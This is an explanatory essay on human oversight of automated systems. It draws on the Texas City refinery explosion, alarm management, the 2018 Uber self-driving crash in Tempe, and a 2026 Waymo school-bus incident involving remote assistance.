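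| Time | Transmitter reading | Level the reading implied | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The level reading fell while the liquid rose. The transmitter was a displacer type, which measures the level by the buoyancy of a body hanging in the liquid. Once the liquid covers the body completely, adding more does not change the buoyancy, but heating the liquid makes it less dense and so reduces the buoyancy, which probably explains why the reading fell. The operator had no reason to find the drop strange, because in his experience the level normally fell as the tower warmed up.

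At 12:41 the pressure rose. The crew thought the bottom of the tower had overheated, and opened a valve to release the pressure. The board operator also began to open the bottom valve, and liquid started to leave at 12:59. This was the right action, but it came so late that it briefly made matters worse, because the hot outgoing liquid warmed the incoming liquid in a heat exchanger. The contents of the tower expanded, began to boil, and spilled over the top at 1:14. Relief valves sent about 196,000 litres into a drum whose stack was open to the air, and a geyser about six metres high rose from the stack. The vapour exploded at 1:20, most likely after it reached an idling pickup truck.

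### What the board operator could not see

In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the board operator had causal power, because he could have opened the valve or stopped the feed at any time that morning. But he lacked epistemic access, because he did not know the true level or that the second alarm had failed. The tower had a sight glass for checking the level by eye, but it had been too dirty to read for several years. Operations staff had reported before the startup that the transmitter needed repair, but supervisors decided there was not enough time.

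However, the control system had enough information to show that something was wrong. It showed about 20,000 barrels a day flowing into the tower and 4,100 flowing out. The outflow figure was false, since almost nothing was leaving, but even by these figures the tower was gaining 15,900 barrels a day, or about 2,000 barrels in three hours. The inflow and outflow were on different screens, and the system did not calculate the difference. BP had not trained its operators to calculate it either, and the startup procedure did not mention it.

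BP's own investigation emphasised that its staff had failed to follow procedures, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). The procedure called for a liquid level of 50 per cent, with the bottom valve under automatic control, but according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, operators had hardly ever followed it. In 15 of the last 19 startups, the liquid had risen beyond the transmitter's range. Operators kept the level high because too little liquid could shut down and damage the furnace, and nobody had taught them what too much could do. Managers had computer records of these startups but never investigated them.

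BP was probably right that following the procedure would have prevented the explosion. The false reading never fell below 78 per cent while the tower was filling, so an automatic controller set to hold the level at 50 per cent would have kept the valve open and drained the tower. But this explains little about why an experienced operator left the valve shut. A procedure that crews routinely break without consequences gives no real protection, and the managers with the records were best placed to notice the pattern.

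### One operator for three units

In 1999, BP cut fixed costs at the refinery by nearly 25 per cent and merged two board operator jobs into one. It later added a third unit to the same job. BP estimated that running all three units in a steady state took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift.

A startup takes much more work than steady running. One study cited by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that an operator's workload more than doubles when a process is upset. If the unit at Texas City accounted for a third of the 10.5 hours of work in a shift, and that work doubled during the startup, the shift would contain 14 hours of work. The refinery's previous owner had calculated that incidents were ten times more likely during startups than in normal operation.

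A 2001 review had called for two board operators at every planned startup, but management did not apply this to the section with the tower. The supervisor who knew the unit left at 10:47 for a family emergency. The other supervisor had little experience with the unit and, like two technicians who could have helped, was busy elsewhere. The board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was sleeping five to six hours a night. The investigators concluded that fatigue probably contributed, since tired people tend to fix on one explanation, and the crew kept responding to the pressure without asking what caused it.

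It is hard to say how much a second operator would have helped. Someone with the same training might well have believed the reading too. But a second person would have had more time to compare the two flow screens, and a supervisor who knew the unit might have asked where the liquid was going. The absent supervisor phoned shortly after 1 p.m., but he too suggested a way to relieve the pressure.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board made 26 recommendations after the explosion and had closed 25 of them by March 2025, according to its publication *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. The recommendations led to changes including an industry standard that limits working hours and another that keeps lightweight trailers out of hazardous areas. The trailer standard would have protected the people who died even with the same mistakes in the control room. In the one open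 recommendation, the board asks OSHA to require a safety review before a company cuts staff or budgets. American refineries must already review equipment changes this way, but they can still remove an operator without a review.

### How many alarms one person can handle

In July 1994, operators at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced too many alarms, whereas too few worked at Texas City. As at Texas City, liquid flowed into a distillation tower for hours while the outlet was shut, which led to an explosion. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists among the causes a valve that the control system showed as open when it was shut, screens that gave no overview of the process, and so many alarms that operators responded less effectively.

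Engineers call it an alarm flood when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) takes this definition from two documents that much of the industry uses. EEMUA 191 is a guideline from an association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2 is an American standard. The lower threshold for ending a flood makes sense because an operator who has just received 11 alarms has not caught up if nine more arrive in the next ten minutes.

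According to ABB, which supplies control systems, EEMUA 191 recommends fewer than one alarm per ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. A table from Emerson, another supplier, gives a slightly looser target of one to two per ten minutes, with alarm floods less than 1 per cent of the time. Many plants far exceed these limits. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering describes thousands of alarms a day as common in the chemical industry.

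If the alarms were evenly spaced and the operator did nothing else, the time available for each would be:

| Alarm rate | Time per alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 2 in 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 10 in 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| 3,000 a day | 29 seconds |

Suppose an operator needs 90 seconds to notice an alarm, find the right screen, work out the cause and act. Ten alarms then take 15 minutes to handle, so if they arrive within ten minutes, about a third are still unhandled at the end of that time. An operator can therefore cope with this rate only briefly and, according to *Chemical Engineering*, only if the alarms are simple.

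A plant can have a low average alarm rate and still have alarm floods. One with 144 alarms a day averages one every ten minutes, which is close to the strictest target. But if all of them arrive within one hour, the operator gets 24 every ten minutes, and the plant is in flood for 4 per cent of the day.

None of these limits would have revealed the problem at Texas City. The first high-level alarm stayed on for about ten hours, from the night shift until the explosion, and the crew ignored it because it came on in nearly every startup. Ten hours is too short for an alarm to count as "stale" in Emerson's table, where the threshold is 24 hours. An engineer trying to improve the plant's figures might have removed this alarm as a nuisance, although it was the only one on the tower that correctly showed the level was too high.

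An alarm can also come too late. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. The high-level alarm on the drum that caught the overflow failed to sound in time. Liquid filled the drum and its stack in less than four minutes, so even a working alarm would have given the operator very little time to find the cause and warn the people in the trailers.

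### What automatic control can take over

The tower had no automatic shutdown to cut off the feed when the liquid rose too high. Such a shutdown would have been simple, and British investigators had recommended one after Milford Haven. The American investigators cite an industry ranking that, like the hierarchy of controls, places operating procedures below automatic shutdowns.

The shutdown would have needed its own sensor. If it had used the existing transmitter and cut the feed at 78 per cent, it would have interrupted most startups, because crews routinely filled the tower beyond that point. They would have had a strong incentive to bypass it, as people had done with the interlock on the machine at Pyeongtaek. A sensor higher up the tower could have let crews fill it to their usual level and still stopped the feed hours before the overflow.

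Newer forms of automation also take over the adjustments. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many sequences of valve movements, usually in a simulation, and receives a score for each. The score might reward pure product, low energy use and a steady level. The program gradually learns which movements lead to high scores. Such a controller can balance several goals at once, whereas a conventional control loop usually holds one quantity near a set value.

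A learned controller still depends on its sensors. If its training data included no case of a nearly full tower with a reading of 78 per cent, it could make the same mistake as the operator, and it could not walk outside to look. But software can compare inflow with outflow every second without getting tired, so a program designed to check its instruments against each other might have caught the error within minutes. Assessments of a learned controller should therefore examine how it behaves when an instrument is wrong, which a record of smooth running does not show.

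*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) cites recent ISO guidance on artificial intelligence in safety-related functions, which includes using conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. On a distillation tower, the learned controller would move the valves while a separate, simpler device would cut the feed at a fixed level. As with robot arms, engineers can then assess the protection without predicting everything the learned software might do. Operators would still handle startups, faulty instruments and unusual faults, tasks for which Bainbridge thought long periods of monitoring prepare people badly.

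AI can also advise an operator without controlling anything. *Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Industries* (2024), a review of 91 articles, describes systems that monitor the operator as well as the process, to adapt their help to the operator's mental state. At Texas City, a single message that the tower was gaining liquid might have been enough. But Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a constant stream of AI alerts and suggestions can overload operators, much as an alarm flood does. A convincing test of such a system would have to include runs in which its advice is wrong, because operators who do well with good advice may still do worse with bad advice than with none.

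### Four modes of oversight for infrastructure

Sharma and Pursiainen propose four modes of oversight for AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids, water supply and transport. Three are human out of the loop, human on the loop and human in the loop. The fourth, human in command, means people set the goals, safety limits and rules in advance, and decide when a matter has to go to a higher level.

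| Mode | What people do | Proposed use |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Nothing during routine operation | Balancing a grid within milliseconds, stopping electrical failures from spreading |
| Human on the loop | Watch and override | Steady operation, predicting when equipment needs maintenance |
| Human in the loop | Approve each action | Restoring service, reconfiguring a network |
| Human in command | Set goals and limits | Large outages, cyberattacks, disaster recovery |

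The modes are meant to work together, and one system may switch between them. Sharma and Pursiainen argue for the proposal from existing research and regulation, and did not test it in a control room.

Power grids do not fit the simple rule the proposal suggests, that machines may stabilise a system quickly without people but may not make high-consequence decisions. Stopping a failure from spreading is among the most consequential things a grid does, yet the proposal assigns it to the fully automated mode because people are too slow. When a short circuit occurs, a protective relay opens a circuit breaker in a fraction of a second. If generation suddenly falls far short of demand, other devices disconnect whole districts to save the rest of the grid. Nobody approves either action, because waiting for approval could cause a much larger blackout.

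In these cases, people make the important decision in advance, when they choose which districts lose power first and at what point. The automatic action is acceptable only if somebody has thought carefully about those settings and reviews them as the grid changes. For example, if a new hospital opens in a district at the top of the list, the list should be revised. In the proposal's terms, the fully automated mode depends on the human-in-command mode even in normal operation, so it would be a mistake to reserve human command for crises.

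Automating a decision can improve safety even when a person has enough time to make it. At Texas City, the tower took three hours to fill, but an automatic shutdown would still have been better because it would not have depended on the operator's understanding of the situation. Stopping the feed was also suitable for automation because stopping too early would have done little more than delay production. Restarting is less suitable because somebody first has to find out why the feed stopped. On a power grid, even an automatic stop can spread a failure, because disconnecting one line shifts its load onto others and may overload them. Engineers therefore have to study the effect on the whole grid before they allow such an action.

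Requiring a person's approval would not have been enough either. The refinery's startup procedure already required people to initial certain steps. A supervisor stopped the alarm checks for lack of time and then initialled them as complete. A trainee initialled the step confirming adequate staffing because his supervisor told him to. The refinery also had a pre-startup review that required senior managers to sign and nonessential people to leave the area, but nobody carried it out.

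The weakest mode of oversight at Texas City was human in command. BP had set no upper limit for the level in the tower. It had a computer program to record when units exceeded their limits, but nobody had ever switched on the feature that reported this to managers. With a limit and these reports, managers would have learned from earlier startups that crews were regularly filling the tower above the highest level anyone could measure.

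## The Uber test driver in Tempe

The board operator at Texas City had about three hours to notice that the tower was overfilling, but someone who supervises a self-driving car may have only a few seconds. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test operator, employed to take over when the car made a mistake, was in the driver's seat.

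The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data and camera video. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the crash almost second by second.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes on a route that Uber had mapped in advance. The road was dry and lit, and the speed limit was 45 miles (72 kilometres) an hour. Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk.

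| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 71 km/h | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | "Other" (an unknown object), predicted to stay still |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle, predicted to stay still |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle, predicted to continue along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Switches several times between vehicle and "other" |
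| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle, predicted to stay still |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle, predicted to continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | "Other", partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle, in the car's path; the software holds back the brakes |
| 1 | – | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | An alarm sounds, and the software plans to slow down gently |
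| 0.02 | 63 km/h | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never correctly predicted her path. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for its type, such as continuing along a lane. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the past positions, so after each change it treated Herzberg as a new object that had never moved, even though she was walking steadily across the road. It gave objects in the "other" class no goal and predicted that they would stay still.

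The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only from the person's movements, and only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one. Uber could have foreseen this problem, because its cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, its operators often encountered people crossing between junctions, and the company trained operators to expect this.

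### Brakes that did not act

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that called for harder or more sudden braking than the software was allowed to use. The limits were a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, and an increase in deceleration of 5 metres per second squared each second. To avoid violent braking for hazards that did not exist, the software suppressed braking for one second in an emergency, so that it could check that the hazard was real or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator to this delay.

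After that second, the car braked hard only if the permitted braking could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed down gently, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

The one-second delay may have mattered less than the limit on how quickly the car could increase its braking. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was roughly 22 metres from Herzberg. If it had started braking immediately within that limit, it would still have hit her at about 56 kilometres an hour, instead of 63. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and made the limit four times higher. With both changes, the car would have hit her at about 37 kilometres an hour. These are rough estimates.

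The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 kilometres an hour in the other three.

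Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But according to the NTSB, a British research centre repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy, and the same model of Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. By the time Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had solved the technical obstacle by changing the frequency of its radars and agreeing with Volvo on which system had priority. Until then, Uber relied on a person for protection that an ordinary buyer of the same car got automatically.

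### One person instead of two

Until autumn 2017, Uber's test cars carried two employees. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other used a laptop to record unusual events. Uber then simplified recording by installing a tablet, and gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. Uber told the NTSB that this change let it put more test cars on the road.

The second employee could have noticed a hazard, and would probably have noticed a colleague looking at a phone, even though watching the road had not been their main job. The remaining operator also had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed that she had last used it more than 19 minutes earlier.

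Vasquez had put her personal phone in the bottom of the centre console before the drive. While the car was moving on public roads, she looked towards that spot 34 per cent of the time. In the last three minutes or so, she looked there 23 times, and seven of these glances lasted at least three seconds. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The camera did not show the phone, so the conclusion that she was watching the show depends on the direction of her gaze and the streaming records.

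Uber prohibited phone use, and its cars had cameras that faced the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine, although its policy called for dismissal. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez. She received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

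At the Tempe centre, 16 supervisors were responsible for 254 operators. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no manager who worked only on safety. It should have concluded from the 18 violations that operators did not reliably watch the road, and that it was probably missing many other cases. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, Uber had real-time oversight in the car but very little systemic oversight of the people who provided it.

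### Why people stop watching

Two effects can make a person worse at watching a machine. The first, which Bainbridge described, is that vigilance declines after about half an hour. In the experiments she cited, Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer for two hours as it moved in small steps around a blank dial, and to report its occasional double steps.

The second effect is automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because they have come to rely on it. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh provided what they called the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be one of the same experiments.

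In the 1992 report, 24 adults worked on a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a target centred and moved fuel between tanks, while a computer monitored four gauges. In every ten-minute block, 16 faults appeared on the gauges. The computer corrected most of them, and the participants had ten seconds to notice and correct each of the others.

For some participants, the computer caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block, and for others it caught nine. For the rest, its reliability alternated between these two levels. The 12 blocks were spread over four sessions, and the computer caught no faults in the last two blocks.

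The two groups performed about equally well in the first block. By the fifth, participants whose computer varied in reliability were catching more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed, while those whose computer had constant reliability were catching far fewer. When the computer failed completely, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up.

Surprisingly, whether the constant level of reliability was high or low made no significant difference. The NTSB, citing other research, says that people become more complacent as a system gets better. This experiment suggests that consistency can matter as much as quality, at least when reliability is between 56 and 88 per cent. A self-driving car that handles the same route the same way every evening is both consistent and fairly reliable.

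In the 1993 paper's two experiments, which had 40 participants in total, people became complacent after about 20 minutes when they had other tasks. When watching the gauges was their only task, they detected faults very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The NTSB's statement that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation is therefore too general.

Vasquez's job was closer to the condition in which people did well. She had almost nothing to do except watch the road, and the phone was a second task she added herself. But the comparison is imperfect, because the experiment's participants had at least two missed faults to find every ten minutes, for half an hour at a time, and knew that researchers were measuring their performance. A test operator may go through a whole shift without an emergency, and people with a dull job tend to look for something else to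 do.

Neither effect fully explains her behaviour that evening. The video stream began at 9:16, about three minutes before the car reached a public road. On the first lap, about 23 minutes before the crash, she also looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, long enough for a car at the speed limit to travel more than 500 metres. A decline in vigilance during the trip cannot explain a distraction that began before it. Complacency that developed over months is more plausible, since she had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. The NTSB calls the distraction a typical effect of complacency, but also an example of deliberate behaviour, and the evidence supports both.

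### From seconds to metres

Even an operator who is watching the road needs time to take over. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the interval between a warning, or a critical event on the road, and the driver's first action, such as braking or steering. Across 520 results, each the average for one group under one set of conditions, the mean was 2.72 seconds. The results ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

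The researchers first compared conditions within the same study. Holding a device, such as a phone, added an average of 1.33 seconds to the takeover time, while looking at a screen without holding it added only 0.29. Drivers were a second faster the second time they had to take over than the first. They were 1.35 seconds slower when they had more time available, so a slow takeover may mean that the driver saw no need to hurry. The figures do not measure how well people drove afterwards, so a fast takeover may be a panicked swerve.

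A car at 72 kilometres an hour travels 20 metres a second, so it covers 54 metres in the 2.72 seconds before the driver does anything. According to the NTSB, the Volvo could brake at 0.92 times the acceleration due to gravity, which would stop it in about another 22 metres.

| Average takeover time | Distance before braking | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2.14 s (driver must monitor the road, Level 2) | 43 m | 65 m |
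| 2.72 s (all conditions) | 54 m | 76 m |
| 3.61 s (holding a device) | 72 m | 94 m |

The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, 74 metres from where it hit Herzberg. She was entering the adjacent lane, and the NTSB thinks an attentive driver would normally have been looking there. A driver with the average Level 2 reaction time would have stopped about nine metres short of her. A driver with the overall average reaction time would have stopped about two metres too late, but the car would have reached her at a much lower speed, and she might have had time to walk clear.

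The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The lower figure seems cautious. The investigators calculated that the operator had to brake within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend, apparently by subtracting the car's stopping time of about two seconds from the 3.9 seconds available. But a car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would cover in the same time at its original speed, so the operator could have waited more than two and a half seconds before braking.

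Even so, the margin was small for anyone slower than average. The averages may also be too optimistic. Zhang and colleagues warn that studies sometimes left out drivers who never reacted, and nearly all the studies used simulators. Most gave drivers a takeover request, whereas Uber's software gave no warning until 0.2 seconds before the impact. The shortest average in the collection is more than three times as long as that, so the alarm came too late to help any driver.

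### Who faced charges

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. The others were Herzberg's crossing, possibly while impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and nobody may use its reports as evidence in a civil claim for damages.

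Arizona's rules relied heavily on having a person in the car. From 1 March 2018, a company that wanted to test cars with nobody inside had to declare in writing that the cars could reach a minimal risk condition if the system failed. A company with an employee on board did not have to submit anything, and the state did not check whether that employee was watching the road.

Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a commentary on the website of the Arizona State Law Journal. Prosecutors never charged the company. In March 2019, a county attorney who reviewed the case found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable.

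Vasquez's case took much longer. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). The judge, named as David Garbarino in Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), accepted the plea and sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The original charge carried at least a year in prison, according to Scripps News. Under the plea agreement, the court could reclassify the conviction as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

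The law journal commentary classifies the car as Level 3 and questions whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly when such a car fails. This would be a good defence for a driver who had been allowed to stop watching the road. But Uber told its operators to watch continuously and to keep their hands and feet near the controls, so they had the duties of a Level 2 driver, however capable the software was meant to be. Vasquez also would not have needed to respond instantly if she had been looking at the road a few seconds earlier.

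### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human operator who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots suddenly had to take over from the autopilot in confusing conditions.

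The outcome in Tempe fits this description well. Prosecutors charged only the operator, not the company that had designed the software, disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and removed the second employee. But the term also implies that the operator had little control, which is much less true of Vasquez. She could have taken over at any moment by braking or steering, and nothing blocked her view of Herzberg.

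Of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose, she had causal power and could have gained epistemic access by looking up. Her self-control is more doubtful, since they accept that a sufficiently dull job can remove it. But someone who struggles to concentrate for an hour can still decide not to start a television show. She had completed a three-week training course and knew the rule against phones. She therefore neglected a duty she was paid to perform, which rules out the simplest version of the crumple zone argument, in which the operator is an innocent scapegoat.

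The operator was at fault, but how much of the blame was hers also depends on what Uber did. A second employee in the car, the Volvo's own automatic braking, or regular checks of the camera recordings might well have prevented the death. Uber had decided against or neglected each of these, although it already knew that some operators used their phones. An employer that knows its workers will sometimes neglect a duty cannot reasonably rely on that duty as the main protection for people outside the car. Herzberg had not agreed to take part in a test, and her safety should not have depended on whether one employee followed a rule.

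There are some reasons for criminal law to treat Vasquez and Uber differently. Vasquez's conduct was a single, recorded act close in time to the death, whereas Uber's decisions were spread over many people and months, and each had a technical or commercial reason. It is usually harder to prove that a particular manager was criminally negligent. This may explain why Uber was not prosecuted, but it also shows how a company can reduce its legal exposure by keeping a person in the driver's seat, even if that is not its intention.

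### Was there a responsibility gap?

A responsibility gap is the opposite problem, in which an autonomous system causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can create such gaps, because neither their makers nor their users can predict or control what the machines will do.

Tempe does not seem to be a case of this. The software's unstable classifications may have been hard to predict in detail, but people had chosen how the software would respond to them. Engineers decided that it should discard an object's past positions, suppress braking for a second and not brake hard to lessen an impact. Others decided who would sit in the car and how often anyone would check on them. They could all foresee the danger without knowing exactly when a classification would change. These people were responsible, and the failure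 was in how the law divided responsibility among them.

A real gap in responsibility could still arise with similar cars. If the software had learned its braking behaviour from data, perhaps no engineer would have chosen the braking delay, and even an attentive operator might have had too little time to correct it. Prosecutors would then have to either blame someone for failing to do the impossible or blame nobody. Some philosophers want designers to prevent this by making sure that a system's actions can be traced to a person who understands it.

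### Safety monitors in robotaxis

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 40 kilometres an hour. According to the NTSB, it put a second employee back in the car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds.

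It is doubtful that the chime alone would have saved Herzberg. If it had sounded three seconds into the last glance, Vasquez would have had about three seconds left before the crash. To stop in time, she would have had to brake within roughly 1.9 seconds of the chime, slightly faster than the Level 2 average. She would probably have hit Herzberg at a lower speed. But the same setting would have triggered the chime several times in the preceding three minutes, and once on the first lap, during the 26.5-second glance. A supervisor who received a report of that glance could have stopped the test more than 20 minutes before the crash. The reports are therefore more valuable than the chime, if someone reads them during the shift and has the authority to call the car back.

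A camera of this kind can detect that someone is looking at the road, but not whether that person has noticed a pedestrian or understood where the pedestrian is going. The experiments suggest that varying the work might also help, for instance with staged hazards on a closed course, so that operators do not learn to expect an uneventful drive. Nobody seems to have shown that this would keep a test operator attentive for months.

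Robotaxi companies now differ in how they use on-board monitors. Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, carries paying passengers with no employee in the car. It still puts people in the driver's seat when it tests in new places, and remote staff can advise the driverless cars. Tesla put a safety monitor in the front passenger seat when it began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. In January 2026, its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that some of its cars there had begun to carry passengers without one.

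A monitor in the passenger seat can do less to prevent a crash than Vasquez could. The monitor may be able to order the car to stop, but has no pedals and cannot easily steer around someone. If the stop command also takes half a second longer than pressing a brake pedal, a car travelling at 72 kilometres an hour covers another ten metres, more than the nine metres by which an average Level 2 driver would have stopped short of Herzberg. A company that moves its monitor out of the driver's seat therefore needs better automatic braking to provide the same protection.

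## Remote assistants for driverless cars

When a company removes the safety monitor from a car, nobody on board can brake if the software makes a mistake. Waymo's cars can still request advice from a remote worker when it is unclear how to proceed. SAE International calls this remote assistance. In remote driving, the remote worker steers, brakes or accelerates. Remote assistants cannot operate the controls, but they can still cause harm because a wrong answer can set a stationary car moving.

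### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop for a bus showing these signals, and to stay stopped. The street had two through lanes each way and no divider. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

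NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that approached a school bus from the opposite direction while students were boarding. The car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle went past before the assistant answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. There was no crash.

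The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) says the passing vehicles prompted the car to request remote assistance. The NTSB gives only the order of events. If The Star is right, human drivers passing illegally made the software less confident in a correct decision.

A human was in the loop for this one action. The assistant could have kept the car where it was, so the condition of effective oversight that failed was probably epistemic access. But the NTSB has not said what the assistant saw. The image may have been unclear, or the assistant may have misread a clear image of the lights or answered too fast. A better camera view would solve the problem only if the image was unclear.

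The assistant's distance from the car does not explain the error. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, raises the possibility that the assistant lacked a US driving licence or received outdated information over a slow connection. But the assistant was in Michigan, and the licence problem the report describes concerns Waymo's overseas staff. The car was standing still, and the stop arms were still out when it moved off, so a picture a fraction of a second old would almost certainly have shown them.

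### Why the car followed the answer

All seven companies that Markey questioned said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Motional said, for example, that its car would not proceed if an object was in its planned path, whatever the assistant suggested.

A car can make that check because its own sensors detect the object. In Austin, the car was asking about the very fact it would have needed in order to check the answer. If the software had been certain that the signals were on, it presumably would not have asked. Nor is there any sign that something was blocking the car's lane. The law on school buses exists because a child may step into a lane that was clear a moment earlier, so a clear lane is poor evidence that it is safe to pass. (The NTSB has not explained the software's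 reasoning, and this is only the likeliest account.)

A wrong "no" sent an empty car past children, whereas a wrong "yes" would only have kept it waiting a little longer. Waymo could therefore require more evidence for a "no", for instance by asking a second assistant. If each assistant wrongly answers "no" once in 100 times, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong only once in 10,000 times. But two people who look at the same poor image will often make the same mistake, so the car should send the second assistant a new image.

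Earlier violations had a different cause. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), attributes them to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the path. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault and updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. After the update, staying still for a bus with active signals was supposed to take priority. In January the car stayed still until the assistant told it that there were no active signals.

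The violations continued after the update. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to review whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that the filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential, and quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March.

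Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reports that the NTSB has also added an incident of 25 March to its investigation. In September 2026 the NTSB's account of the January incident was still preliminary and gave no probable cause. Nobody has published how many of the later violations involved a remote assistant. If many did, a software update that only makes cars wait for the bus will not be enough.

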